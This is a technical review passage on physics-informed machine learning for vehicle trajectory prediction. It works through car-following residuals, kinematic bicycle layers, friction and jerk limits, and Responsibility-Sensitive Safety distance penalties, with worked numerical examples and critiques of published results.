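In the running example, the correction must be +3.83 m/s² to turn the equation's −4.33 into the recorded −0.5. The loss doesn't penalize a correction of that size, so the equation's error causes no lasting bias where data are plentiful. Where there are no data, the prediction stays close to the equation as long as the correction stays small. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee a small correction, but a designer could cap it at, say, 1 m/s² in either direction.

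*A Physics Enhanced Residual Learning (PERL) Framework for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023) added a recurrent network to a classical car-following equation. On recorded trajectories, the combination predicted better than equations alone, plain networks and networks trained with a physics loss. It also converged quickly.

Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, try to explain why. A ReLU network draws a curve out of straight pieces. If a function's slope never exceeds L over an interval of length w, then even in the worst case

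L w² / (4ε)

pieces are enough to keep the total error below ε. A gentler function needs fewer pieces and therefore fewer weights. In the paper's illustration the target is cos x − sin x and the equation supplies cos x. Subtracting it lowers the steepest slope from 1.41 to 1, which cuts the number of pieces by about 29%. Similar arguments give faster training and smaller data requirements.

All of this assumes that the correction is less steep than the original function. Liang and colleagues justify this by saying that the equation captures the main trend, but a bad equation can make the correction steeper than the original. At the state in the running example, the Intelligent Driver Model's acceleration rises by 0.33 m/s² per metre of gap, while the linear equation fitted to the adaptive-cruise car in the previous section rises by 0.052. If that car were the target, the correction would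 need a slope of −0.28, about five times as steep as the original function. Calibrating the Intelligent Driver Model to the car would reduce the mismatch, but the theory doesn't predict by how much.

### Identifying one car from a few seconds

An equation should help most when a model has to learn how one particular car behaves, because the model then necessarily has very little data. Li, Meng and colleagues give their model 5, 7 or 11 seconds of a car's driving and have it predict what the car does next.

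They first calibrate either the Intelligent Driver Model or a linear equation of the same form as OVRV to those few seconds, then add a correction with only nine or ten coefficients. For the linear equation, the correction is a weighted sum of a constant, the gap, the speed, the relative speed, and their squares and products. A penalty on large coefficients can keep the result close to the equation when the data provide little information.

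The researchers also fit the correction to changes in speed over longer windows, rather than to accelerations calculated from neighbouring speed readings. If two readings 0.1 s apart are each off by 0.05 m/s, the calculated acceleration can be off by 1 m/s². Over 2 s, the same errors put the calculated average acceleration off by at most 0.05 m/s². In noisy simulations, using longer windows reduced the error in the recovered acceleration function by 74.5%.

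On OpenACC, a set of recordings of production cars with adaptive cruise control, the model built on the linear equation had a speed error 16.0% lower than the best neural network's. On the team's own recordings of two identical cars, its error was 15.4% lower. The version built on the Intelligent Driver Model took about 20 milliseconds to fit and predict, so a car could repeat the process continually for the vehicles around it.

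Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it. The model receives the leader's actual speed during the period it predicts, which a car on the road wouldn't have. And the prediction results on OpenACC come from cruise control, which follows a fixed rule, whereas people are less consistent. When Li, Meng and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to both, its remaining errors varied about eleven times as much for human drivers as for cruise control. The difference was enough to distinguish the two with 85.4% balanced accuracy. It also suggests that a short fit will describe a person much less well than it describes cruise control.

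### When a physics loss fails

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling*, propose a strict test that a physics-informed model passes only if its error is at least 1% lower than that of both the plain network and the equation alone.

They applied it to models of traffic flow, which predict the density and average speed of traffic along a road instead of the motion of single cars. The equations start from the rule that the number of cars on a stretch of road changes only when cars enter or leave. Using detector data from Utah, the researchers tuned the weight on the physics term for two such equations. The physics loss changed the density error by less than 0.5% in both cases, once for the worse, and reduced the speed error by 0.6% and 1.2%. They count both models as failures. (No version was much good at density.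 The error was about 0.63 on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.)

One explanation they offer is based on how training works. Each step moves the network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When the loss has two terms, that direction is a weighted mix of the one that reduces the data error and the one that reduces the physics error. Suppose the step that would improve predictions points north. If the data term points north-east and the physics term north-west, a mix can point north and beat both. If the physics term points east instead, every mix is worse than following the data alone.

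Lei and colleagues state this as a theorem, in which the best direction must lie between the other two and within 90° of each. The 90° limit is stricter than necessary, because directions 60° to one side of the best direction and 100° to the other can still be mixed to produce it.

To see how often mixing helped, they tried all three steps at every stage of training. The mixed step improved predictions most in only 8.4% of stages for one equation and 4.0% for the other. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper reports no comparable figure for a model that succeeded. The steps also differ in length in the paper's update formulas. The mixed step multiplies the data gradient by 100 and the physics gradient by 120 or 5,000, while the separate steps use no multiplier. A mixed step could therefore do badly because it was too long, even if its direction was right.

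The other explanation is that the data were too coarse. The detectors stood between about 110 m and 1,200 m apart and reported five-minute averages. A wave of braking can pass a detector well within five minutes, so the average hides it. A network fitted to these averages predicts smooth traffic, which satisfies the equation almost perfectly. The physics error is then small even though the network has missed the waves, so including that error in the loss corrects almost nothing.

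A rough rule from numerical simulation is that the time between readings should be no longer than the detector spacing divided by the top speed. For detectors 483 m apart and speeds up to 30 m/s, that limit is 16 s, but the actual readings were 300 s apart. An earlier study in which a physics loss succeeded used readings every 1.5 s, well within its limit in most of its tests. Lei and colleagues accept that the rule is only a guideline for neural networks.

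They also trained the networks on the physics term alone. Accuracy fell sharply for one equation and became erratic for the other, which they take as evidence that the physics term was invalid. This is weak evidence, because without any data a flow equation has many solutions, including one with the same density everywhere, and nothing in the training favors the solution that matches the Utah traffic.

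### What carries over to single vehicles

The problem of misleadingly small physics errors mostly doesn't carry over to car-following equations. A flow equation relates the network's own rates of change to each other, so a smooth but wrong answer can satisfy it. A car-following equation gives a specific acceleration for each state, and the physics term compares the network's output directly with that acceleration. Training on the physics term alone would produce a copy of the equation.

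Smoothing the data leaves a milder version of the averaging problem. Mo and colleagues estimated each speed from positions up to 0.7 s before and after, then filtered both speed and acceleration. Noisy tracks make such smoothing necessary, but it flattens short bursts of hard braking. An equation calibrated to smoothed data may understate this braking, and a physics loss would then train the network to reproduce the error.

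The conflict between gradients applies in full here too. In the running example, the data pull the network's prediction towards −0.5 m/s² and the equation pulls it towards −4.33 m/s². Training stops at −1.65 m/s², where the two cancel. The equation may also suit some kinds of vehicle but not others. *A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025) argues that existing physics-loss and residual methods can't adapt to electric powertrains, because rapid acceleration and regenerative braking follow different patterns.

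### Treating data and physics as separate objectives

A second paper by Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling*, drops the weighted sum of data error and physics error. At each training step, their method searches for a direction for updating the model that reduces both errors.

The most successful method, dual cone gradient descent, updates the model only in directions that increase neither error. One version scales both gradients to the same length and moves in the direction halfway between them, so a term with a very large gradient can't dominate. Training stops when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because no step can then reduce both errors.

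The researchers tested the method on the car-following network of Mo and colleagues, using its published code. The table gives the RMSE and its spread. The units are presumably metres and metres per second, though the paper doesn't state them.

| Training method | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (0.9 data, 0.1 physics) | 8.06 ± 4.00 | 0.860 ± 0.136 |
| Weights adjusted by how fast each error falls | 7.75 ± 2.85 | 0.784 ± 0.105 |
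| Older multi-objective method | 7.61 ± 2.54 | 0.790 ± 0.117 |
| Dual cone, halfway direction | 5.73 ± 0.21 | 0.649 ± 0.009 |

The average position error fell by 29%, and the spread across runs shrank to about a twentieth of what it had been. The smaller spread may be the more important result, because a good run with fixed weights could well match the new method, but a designer might need several attempts to get one. On the Utah traffic-flow data, the new methods made almost no difference, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the coarse readings.

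The car-following comparison uses one fixed weight, and there is no sign that the researchers tuned it for this test, so a better weight might have closed part of the gap. The comparison also leaves out a plain network and the equation alone. The results therefore show that one way of training the physics-informed model beat the others, but not whether the model failed by the group's own definition.

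The method also does not remove the bias from a wrong equation. In the running example, reducing one error increases the other at any acceleration between −4.33 and −0.5 m/s², so training could stop anywhere in that range. A fixed weight at least lets the designer choose an acceleration close to that of the recorded drivers.

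## How can predicted trajectories be kept physically drivable?

The most reliable method is to have the network predict acceleration and steering, then calculate positions from them with a model of vehicle motion. The predicted car then can't slide sideways or spin on the spot. But most published versions ignore tyre grip, so at motorway speed they still allow turns that no car could make.

### The kinematic bicycle model

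A car's wheels roll forwards but barely slide sideways in normal driving, so a car has to move to change direction. The kinematic bicycle model captures this by merging the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. In *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) attached this model to a neural network in a form that most later work builds on.

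| Quantity | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Position x | v cos(ψ + β) |
| Position y | v sin(ψ + β) |
| Heading ψ | (v / l_r) sin β |
| Speed v | a |

with β = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) × tan γ )

The two controls are the acceleration, a, and the steering angle of the front wheel, γ. The distances from the car's centre to its front and rear axles are l_f and l_r. The angle β is the difference between the direction the centre travels and the direction the car points. It is zero on a straight road. In a left turn, the rear wheel rolls along the car's axis while the front wheel rolls to the left, so the centre travels in a direction between the two.

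The heading changes at a rate proportional to speed, so a stationary car can't rotate. A limit on the steering angle also sets a minimum turning radius, l_r / sin β, which is the same at every speed. With both axles 1.4 m from the centre and a steering limit of 45°, the minimum radius is 3.1 m.

### Two time steps by hand

At each time step, the network outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. A kinematic layer clips both to fixed limits, then uses these equations to compute the next position, heading, and speed. Cui and colleagues use steps of 0.1 s and limit acceleration to 8 m/s² and steering angle to 45°, roughly the limits of a mid-size saloon.

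Suppose a car with the dimensions above starts at 10 m/s, heading along the x-axis, and the network first outputs −2 m/s² and 5° to the left. Then β is 2.50°, and after 0.1 s

x = 10 × cos 2.50° × 0.1 = 0.999 m

y = 10 × sin 2.50° × 0.1 = 0.044 m

heading = (10 / 1.4) × sin 2.50° × 0.1 = 0.0312 radians = 1.79°

speed = 10 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.8 m/s

For the second step, the network outputs an acceleration of −10 m/s² and again a steering angle of 5°. The layer clips the acceleration to −8 m/s². The centre now travels at 1.79 + 2.50 = 4.29° to the x-axis.

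| | Start | After 0.1 s | After 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 m | 0.999 m | 1.976 m |
| y | 0 m | 0.044 m | 0.117 m |
| Heading | 0° | 1.79° | 3.54° |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 9.8 m/s | 9.0 m/s |

Training compares the predicted positions with the recorded ones. If the real car was at y = 0.147 m after 0.2 s, the prediction is 3 cm too far to the right. One more degree of steering in the first step would move the predicted position 1.5 cm to the left. Because every equation is differentiable, training can calculate this effect and increase the steering. The recordings therefore don't need to include steering angles, which is useful because observers can't see a passing car's steering wheel.

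Early controls affect the final position most. If a car steered by one degree for the first 0.1 s and otherwise drove straight at 10 m/s, its position after 6 s would shift by almost 40 cm.

The layer calculates each step's displacement from the speed at the start of the step, which affects training. The hard braking in the second step, for example, doesn't change the car's position until the third. *X-TRACK* (Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn, 2025), a predictor for motorways, adds the usual term for acceleration within a step, which would put the car 5 cm further back after 0.2 s.

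Clipping changes outputs of −10 m/s² and −9 m/s² to the same value, −8 m/s². The resulting positions are identical, so the position error doesn't indicate which way to adjust the outputs during training. Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, instead pass the outputs through a tanh function scaled to the limits, which flattens gradually but always has some slope.

### What Cui and colleagues found

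Cui and colleagues at Uber's self-driving group recorded 240 hours of driving in several US cities. After removing stationary vehicles, they had 7.8 million data points, each describing one vehicle at one moment. Their network took an overhead image of the map and surrounding traffic and predicted three possible trajectories of up to 6 s, each with a probability. The scores below are for the most probable trajectory.

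A trajectory was counted as infeasible if its turning radius at any point fell below the minimum for that type of vehicle, about 3 m for a mid-size saloon.

| Output of the network | Position error at 6 s | Heading error at 6 s | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.25 m | 7.69° | 26.0% |
| Positions and headings, separately | 4.32 m | 7.09° | 20.7% |
| Straight line at constant speed | 5.79 m | 8.00° | 0% |
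| Constant turning rate and acceleration | 4.61 m | 8.68° | 0% |
| Kinematic layer | 4.21 m | 4.92° | 0% |

The zero in the last row follows from the design, because the steering limit and the minimum radius are two forms of the same limit. The 4 cm improvement in position is about 1%, and the paper gives only one result per model, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

The large improvement in heading is useful because heading determines which patch of road a car occupies. For a car 4.5 m long, an error of 7.69° moves the front bumper 30 cm sideways, and an error of 4.92° moves it 19 cm. Part of the improvement arises because the first network predicted only positions, so the researchers had to calculate its headings from the direction between successive points. The network that predicted headings directly is a fairer comparison, and the kinematic layer's heading error was still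 31% lower than that network's.

Cui and colleagues attribute most of the 26% to slow and stopping vehicles, which makes the figure less alarming. A car moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in one step, so if the next predicted point is 5 cm too far to one side, the car appears to turn 45° within a few centimetres. That fails the radius test, but a 5 cm error in position would hardly affect a planner. The paper doesn't report how many infeasible trajectories belonged to vehicles moving at normal speed, where a predicted impossible turn could make an automated car brake or swerve unnecessarily.

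A feasible prediction isn't necessarily accurate. A straight line at constant speed is always drivable, but it had the largest position error in the table. The model with a constant turning rate and acceleration was also always feasible, and it still had larger errors than the unconstrained network. Cui and colleagues suggest that this model is too rigid for complex manoeuvres, such as slowing into a bend and then straightening up. The bicycle model, by contrast, lets the network change both controls at every step.

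Cui and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the equations on its own, using a recurrent output stage whose step-by-step structure resembles the kinematic layer. This network had the same position error as the plain network, and 22.9% of its trajectories were infeasible.

In *Imagining The Road Ahead*, Ścibior, Lioutas and colleagues (2021) placed a bicycle model inside a small traffic simulator, where the learned model's outputs determine its next inputs. They trained the whole system on recordings of intersections, roundabouts and ramps. When they replaced the bicycle model's equations with free changes in position, heading and speed, the errors rose and some of the simulated cars drove sideways or spun.

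### Friction

A car travelling at speed v around a bend of radius R accelerates sideways at v² / R. A turn of 3 m radius at 20 m/s (72 km/h) passes Cui and colleagues' test, but it requires 400 / 3 = 133 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than 13 times gravity. Tyres can supply at most the friction coefficient times gravity. With a coefficient of 0.8, typical for dry asphalt, that is 7.8 m/s², so the tightest possible radius at 20 m/s is about 51 m. A car with a 2.8 m wheelbase needs only about 3° of steering for such a bend, so the layer's limit of 45° is far too loose at this speed.

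Other fixed limits have similar problems. Baden and colleagues limit curvature (1 / R) to 0.3 per metre. Chugh and colleagues limit the turning rate to 71.26° per second.

| Limit | Tightest radius at 1 m/s | Largest sideways acceleration at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle of 45° | 3 m | 133 m/s² |
| Curvature of 0.3 per metre | 3.3 m | 120 m/s² |
| Turning rate of 71.26° per second | 0.8 m | 25 m/s² |
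| Friction coefficient of 0.8 | 0.13 m | 7.8 m/s² |

The turning-rate limit is too loose both at 20 m/s, where it permits turns that need three times the available grip, and in a traffic jam, where it permits turns much tighter than any car can make. It would even let a stationary car rotate, because the turning rate in *X-TRACK* doesn't depend on speed. A friction limit alone wouldn't rule out impossibly tight turns at walking pace, so a layer needs both a steering limit and a friction limit.

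Braking and cornering also share the same grip. To a good approximation,

(braking)² + (sideways acceleration)² ≤ (friction coefficient × gravity)²

In the second step of the worked example, the car brakes at 8 m/s² while turning with a sideways acceleration of 3.0 m/s². The combined acceleration is 8.5 m/s², which is more than dry asphalt provides, even though each control is within the layer's limits.

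A designer could add this rule to the layer by first clipping the acceleration and then capping the steering angle so that the sideways acceleration stays within the remaining grip. The cap would shrink with the square of speed. The friction coefficient is hard to choose because it is much lower on wet roads and ice, and a predictor can rarely measure it for another car. Assuming good grip is safer, because too low a coefficient would exclude manoeuvres that drivers perform.

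Training on real driving makes a model unlikely to predict a 3 m turn at 20 m/s. But like the penalties discussed earlier, it doesn't guarantee physically drivable predictions in rare situations.

### Jerk

The bicycle model doesn't limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so a layer with Cui and colleagues' limits can go from full braking to full acceleration in one step, a jerk of 160 m/s³.

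In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied driving policies (networks that select a vehicle's next control) trained by trial and error in a simulator. Without limits on jerk in the simulator's bicycle model, the policies learned to avoid collisions by braking and steering violently at the last moment. These manoeuvres earned good safety scores, but no passenger would tolerate them.

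When a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, clipping them to comfortable values can make many of them identical. Suppose the set contains thirteen steering angles, evenly spaced from −45° to 45°. At 20 m/s, even the friction limit allows only about 3° either way, so clipping leaves only the left limit, straight ahead and the right limit as distinct choices. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead recalculate the permitted range at every step and spread the whole set of actions across it, with the middle one usually repeating the previous action. On a large set of recorded traffic scenes and a hand-built slalom, this kept comfort violations below 1%, and the policy navigated better than policies that used clipped actions or controlled jerk directly.

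Their limits are based on comfort rather than on what a vehicle can physically do. A planner can reasonably follow them in normal driving, but a predictor that did so could never forecast an emergency stop, one of the most important events to predict. A predictor's jerk limit should reflect how fast brakes and steering can respond.

### Errors in the model and the starting state

The bicycle model assumes that tyres don't slip. *ZipMPC* (2025) describes it as useful mainly at low to medium speeds, because it leaves out tyre forces and sideways velocity. According to *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the model's error grows with speed and curvature, so a car can leave its lane even when the planned path stays inside it. Planners usually allow for this with a fixed safety margin. In forecasts of ordinary driving, where drivers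 stay well below the limit of grip, the error is small compared with the uncertainty about what the driver will do.

The limits also have to suit the vehicle. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) converted the turning circle of a real test car into bicycle-model limits and obtained a minimum radius of 4.79 m and a maximum steering angle of 33.83°. Generic limits of 3 m and 45° would allow turns this car can't make.

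An error in the starting state can do more harm. The kinematic layer starts from a tracking system's estimate of the vehicle's position, heading and speed. At 10 m/s, a heading error of 1° puts the predicted position about 1 m to one side after 6 s, and a speed error of 0.5 m/s puts it 3 m too far forward or back. A network that outputs positions can learn to compensate for systematic tracking errors. With a kinematic layer, the network has to correct them by adding acceleration or steering that the real car didn't make. The resulting trajectory is drivable only from the incorrect starting state.

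The equations also allow a braking car's speed to drop below zero, which would make the car reverse, so the layer needs a separate rule to keep a stopped car still.

### When feasibility costs accuracy

*TPK* extends kinematic layers to pedestrians and cyclists and gives the clearest example of a loss of accuracy. Baden and colleagues built on HPTR, an existing predictor, and used Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 urban scenes. For vehicles and cyclists, they used the unicycle model, which is simpler than the related bicycle model. It treats each road user as a point that always moves in the direction it faces. It doesn't need axle positions, which a tracker can only estimate. Pedestrians can step sideways, so the pedestrian model takes separate accelerations in two directions, each up to 8 m/s², with a top speed of 10 m/s.

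| Trajectories | With excessive acceleration | With excessive curvature | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 11.0% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Predicted by HPTR | 56.0% | 42.0% | 88.0% |
| Predicted by *TPK* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is surprising because real road users must have driven or walked every recorded trajectory. The recordings contain tracking errors, including vehicle accelerations of up to 202 m/s². A model that predicts only physically feasible motion can't reproduce these errors, yet the benchmark counts every deviation from the recording as a mistake.

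Baden and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by choosing, at each step, the permitted controls that brought the model closest to the recording. The average displacement error was still 0.206 m. They call this a lower bound on the error of any feasible predictor, but choosing the best control one step at a time may not give the best trajectory overall, so the true bound may be lower.

The same test shows how much error a wrong feasibility prior can introduce. For pedestrians, the chosen model reproduced the recordings with an error of 0.2 mm, while the unicycle model, which only allows them to turn in smooth curves, had an error of 52 cm.

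In the full predictor, adding the kinematic layers raised the average displacement error of the best of six trajectories from 0.82 to 1.05 m. The error rose most for cyclists, from 1.07 to 1.46 m. The paper states separate limits only for vehicles and pedestrians. If cyclists share the vehicles' minimum turning radius of 3.3 m, the layers exclude turns that a slow bicycle can easily make, which could explain part of the increase.

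The finished *TPK* model, which also represents interactions in a new way, reduced the overall error to 0.90 m. But it trained for 30 passes through the data, while the baseline reached 0.82 m with only 15. The original HPTR, trained for 75 passes with a different loss, reached 0.69 m. Baden and colleagues attribute almost all of the remaining gap to the kinematic layer and consider the trade-off worthwhile.

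Other studies found that a kinematic layer improved accuracy. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Dual-Attention Network for Multi-Agent Prediction and Tracking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares a predictor with and without the layer on INTERACTION, the dataset Ścibior and colleagues also used. Chugh and colleagues compared two networks on highD, which contains drone recordings of German motorways, and a later paper reports their average errors.

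| Study and data | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues, roundabouts, average over 5 s | 0.85 m | 0.68 m |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, intersections, average over 5 s | 0.88 m | 0.77 m |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, motorway ramps, average over 5 s | 0.95 m | 0.86 m |
| Chugh and colleagues, motorways, average over 5 s | 1.14 m | 0.56 m |
| Cui and colleagues, city streets, at 6 s | 4.25 m | 4.21 m |
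| Baden and colleagues, city streets, average over 6 s, best of six | 0.82 m | 1.05 m |

The quality of the recordings may explain much of the difference. Ścibior and colleagues report that the bicycle model fits the vehicle tracks in INTERACTION almost perfectly, so a layer based on it excludes almost none of the recorded motion against which predictions are scored. Cui and colleagues' tracker used the bicycle model to estimate the recorded motion, so their training and test data were already nearly feasible. Only Baden and colleagues report many impossible recordings, and only they found a clear loss of accuracy. The studies also differ in their networks and road types, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Scoring *TPK* and HPTR against cleaned recordings would test it.

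The large improvement on motorways may have another cause, because Chugh and colleagues changed the network's inputs as well as its output. The network without the layer receives positions, speeds and accelerations, while the one with the layer receives only accelerations and turning rates. The network with the layer also does not receive the gap to the vehicle ahead. Its trajectories obey the equations of motion, but the layer does not stop them from passing through another car.

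### Passing uncertainty through the motion model

A planner needs to know how far off a prediction could be. With a kinematic layer, the network can predict a range of accelerations and steering angles, which the layer's equations can convert into a range of positions. Li, Ma and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One draws many random sets of controls and runs each one through the equations. The other replaces the equations with straight-line approximations around the current state, which gives a bell-shaped distribution of positions directly. The second is faster but generally less accurate, especially when a driver might do one of two very different things.

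Chugh and Dorn (2026) use random draws in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*. Their version of *X-TRACK* predicts a mean and a variance for the acceleration and turning rate at each step. To also capture uncertainty in the network itself, they either train several networks or randomly switch off parts of one.

Using several networks reduced the average displacement error from 0.56 to 0.44 m and the final error from 1.76 to 1.49 m. Averaging several networks often improves predictions by itself, and the paper doesn't compare its method with the same networks predicting uncertainty directly in positions. Switching off parts of one network instead barely changed the average error (0.54 m) and slightly increased the final error (1.79 m).

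Chugh and Dorn then used 685 separate scenarios to rescale the predicted regions, aiming for them to contain the true position 95% of the time. On the test data, the regions contained it 95.4% of the time with several networks and 95.7% with one. These are averages over all scenarios, so coverage could be much lower in rare ones such as emergency braking.

The method draws each step's controls independently, which is unlike real driving. If the acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and the model takes 25 steps per second, independent draws largely cancel out, and the position after 5 s has a standard deviation of only 1.3 m. If the driver kept to one randomly chosen acceleration throughout, that standard deviation would be 12.5 m. Larger variances at each step can make up the difference, but they make the sampled trajectories very jerky. Even with an acceleration standard deviation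 of 1 m/s², the typical jerk between neighbouring steps is about 35 m/s³.

Averaging trajectories can also undo the benefit of the layer, because the average may not obey the equations even when each sampled trajectory does. For example, averaging a left turn and a right turn at a junction gives a trajectory that goes straight ahead and stops.

### Physics without a kinematic layer

Some recent predictors use vehicle physics to guide the network without constraining the final positions. *Great GATsBi* (2025), a predictor for cyclists, calculates four simple forecasts, including one at constant speed and one from bicycle kinematics, and gives them to the network as inputs. The network can learn to ignore them during training, as it can with other engineered inputs.

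*SIPTraj* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarises a road user's current motion in six numbers that describe its speed, acceleration, direction and tendency to turn. The network converts these into a "physics query", which it uses to correct the predicted positions at every stage of refinement. The training loss also penalises acceleration, jerk and curvature. The table shows the effect of each part on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore.

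| Version | Average displacement error, best of five |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.203 m |
| Penalties only | 1.184 m |
| Physics queries only | 1.176 m |
| Both | 1.137 m |

The full version reduced the error by 5.5%, so information about current motion seems to help. Both parts are soft constraints and the model outputs unrestricted coordinates, so it can still predict infeasible trajectories. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so the paper's claim that its predictions are feasible remains untested.

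*Physics-informed Diffusion Mamba Transformer for Real-world Driving* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds physics to a diffusion model that plans the vehicle's own path by gradually refining random noise into a trajectory. The model's physics module is a port-Hamiltonian network, which describes a system by its energy and by the forces that add or remove energy, such as those of an engine or brakes.

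The physics is much simpler than the name suggests. Zhou and colleagues assume a flat road and ignore drag, which leaves only kinetic energy, p² / (2m), where p is momentum and m is mass. The equations then reduce to

rate of change of position = p / m = velocity

rate of change of momentum = force = m × acceleration

This is Newton's second law. A small network estimates the acceleration from the scene and the car's average acceleration over the previous half second. The module doesn't include a steering angle, wheelbase or friction limit, so it can smooth a trajectory but can't rule out sideways motion or an impossibly tight turn.

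Zhou and colleagues tested the planner in nuPlan, a simulator that scores driving from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, time-to-collision and other measures, with heavy deductions for collisions the car causes. The physics module raised the score from 90.89 to 92.45 when other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, and from 85.45 to 87.09 when they reacted to the car. A change to the network's architecture unrelated to physics raised the scores more, by 2.97 and 4.07 points. The researchers also report smoother acceleration and steering, but they illustrate this with a single left turn and don't measure how often the planned trajectories break physical limits.

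## How are safe distances and road edges built into training and outputs?

A path that a car can physically drive may still lead into the back of a lorry or onto the verge. Designers either penalise such paths during training or restrict the model's output to actions that a safety rule permits. Penalties have made planned paths much more drivable, and restricting the output eliminated crashes in one simulated test. Both approaches rely on assumptions about sensors and other drivers. A rule that improves a planner can also make a predictor worse.

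### The safe following distance, term by term

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for how careful an automated car has to be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a rule that allows proofs, because test driving alone takes too long. They estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to show statistically that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver, and any software change would mean starting over.

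The rule for following another car starts from a bad but plausible case. The leader suddenly brakes hard. The follower needs a response time, ρ, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes less hard than the leader. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, a is the follower's highest acceleration during the response time, b is the least braking it then applies, and B is the hardest braking expected of the leader. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

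The running example uses a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance covered before responding, at the present speed | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance from accelerating in that time | 0.25 m |
| (v + aρ)² / (2b) | Follower's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
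| u² / (2B) | Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 14.1 m |

The safe distance is 51.3 m, so the 30 m gap is 21 m too short, although the time to collision is 6 s. If the assumed case occurred, the follower would hit the stationary leader at about 13 m/s.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, which is enough because the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or the end.

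### How the assumed braking rates change the answer

This table gives the safe distance for the same two cars under other assumptions.

| Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at 6 m/s² | Leader brakes at 8 m/s² | Leader stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 46.6 m | 51.3 m | 65.4 m |
| 5 m/s² | 35.6 m | 40.3 m | 54.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 28.3 m | 32.9 m | 47.0 m |

The 30 m gap is safe only if both cars brake at 6 m/s². The follower's own braking matters most here, and its designers can test that, but they can't know how hard the car ahead will brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that ruling out every rear-end crash would mean always keeping the distance needed behind a race car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic can't flow normally if every car ahead is treated as a stationary obstacle, which is what assuming that the leader can stop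 instantly amounts to. They want regulators to set the assumed values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* lists suggested values, which it describes as open for discussion.

### What the rule proves

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the follower may still accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, but must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car never hits the car ahead if it always responds this way. Each dangerous period begins at a gap where this response is just enough to prevent a collision, and ends with the follower stopped or back at a safe distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in continuous motion, to confirm the result for movement along a lane.

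The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than B and never reverses, and that the follower starts at a safe distance. It therefore doesn't cover the follower in the running example, which is already 21 m too close.

It also requires correct measurements. An error of 0.5 m/s in the leader's speed changes the safe distance in the example by only 0.9 m, but road conditions matter far more. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that a change in the environment can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle followed the rules. If the follower drove onto ice and could brake at only 2 m/s², while the leader still had good grip, the safe distance would increase from 51 to 106 m.

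RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, a situation counts as dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, so a car may drive alongside another in the next lane.

### Penalties in the training loss

The simplest way to use a safe distance in training is a hinge penalty, which is zero when the gap is long enough and otherwise equals the missing distance:

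penalty = max(0, safe distance − gap)

In the example it is 21.3 m. Driving 1 m/s slower would shorten the safe distance by 5.6 m, so the penalty pushes the model strongly towards lower speeds. Once the gap is safe, the penalty has zero gradient and no longer changes the model. Many designers square the penalty, which makes the gradient large for big violations but close to zero for small ones, so small violations tend to remain after training.

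The weight λ on the penalty determines how far the model departs from the recorded drivers. Suppose they keep a gap of 30 m and the model chooses a gap g to minimise

(g − 30)² + λ (51.3 − g)²

With a squared penalty, the model keeps a gap of 31.9 m at λ = 0.1 and 40.7 m at λ = 1. No finite λ brings the gap to 51.3 m. An unsquared penalty reaches 51.3 m once λ is at least 42.6, but the model then no longer imitates the drivers' gap at all.

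A collision-overlap penalty measures the area shared by the outlines of two vehicles. Its gradient vanishes in two situations where it would be useful for training. If the vehicles miss each other by a centimetre, the overlap is zero, so the penalty doesn't push them further apart. If a motorcycle's outline lies entirely inside a lorry's, a small movement in any direction leaves the shared area unchanged. A penalty based on the distance between the vehicles can avoid both problems.

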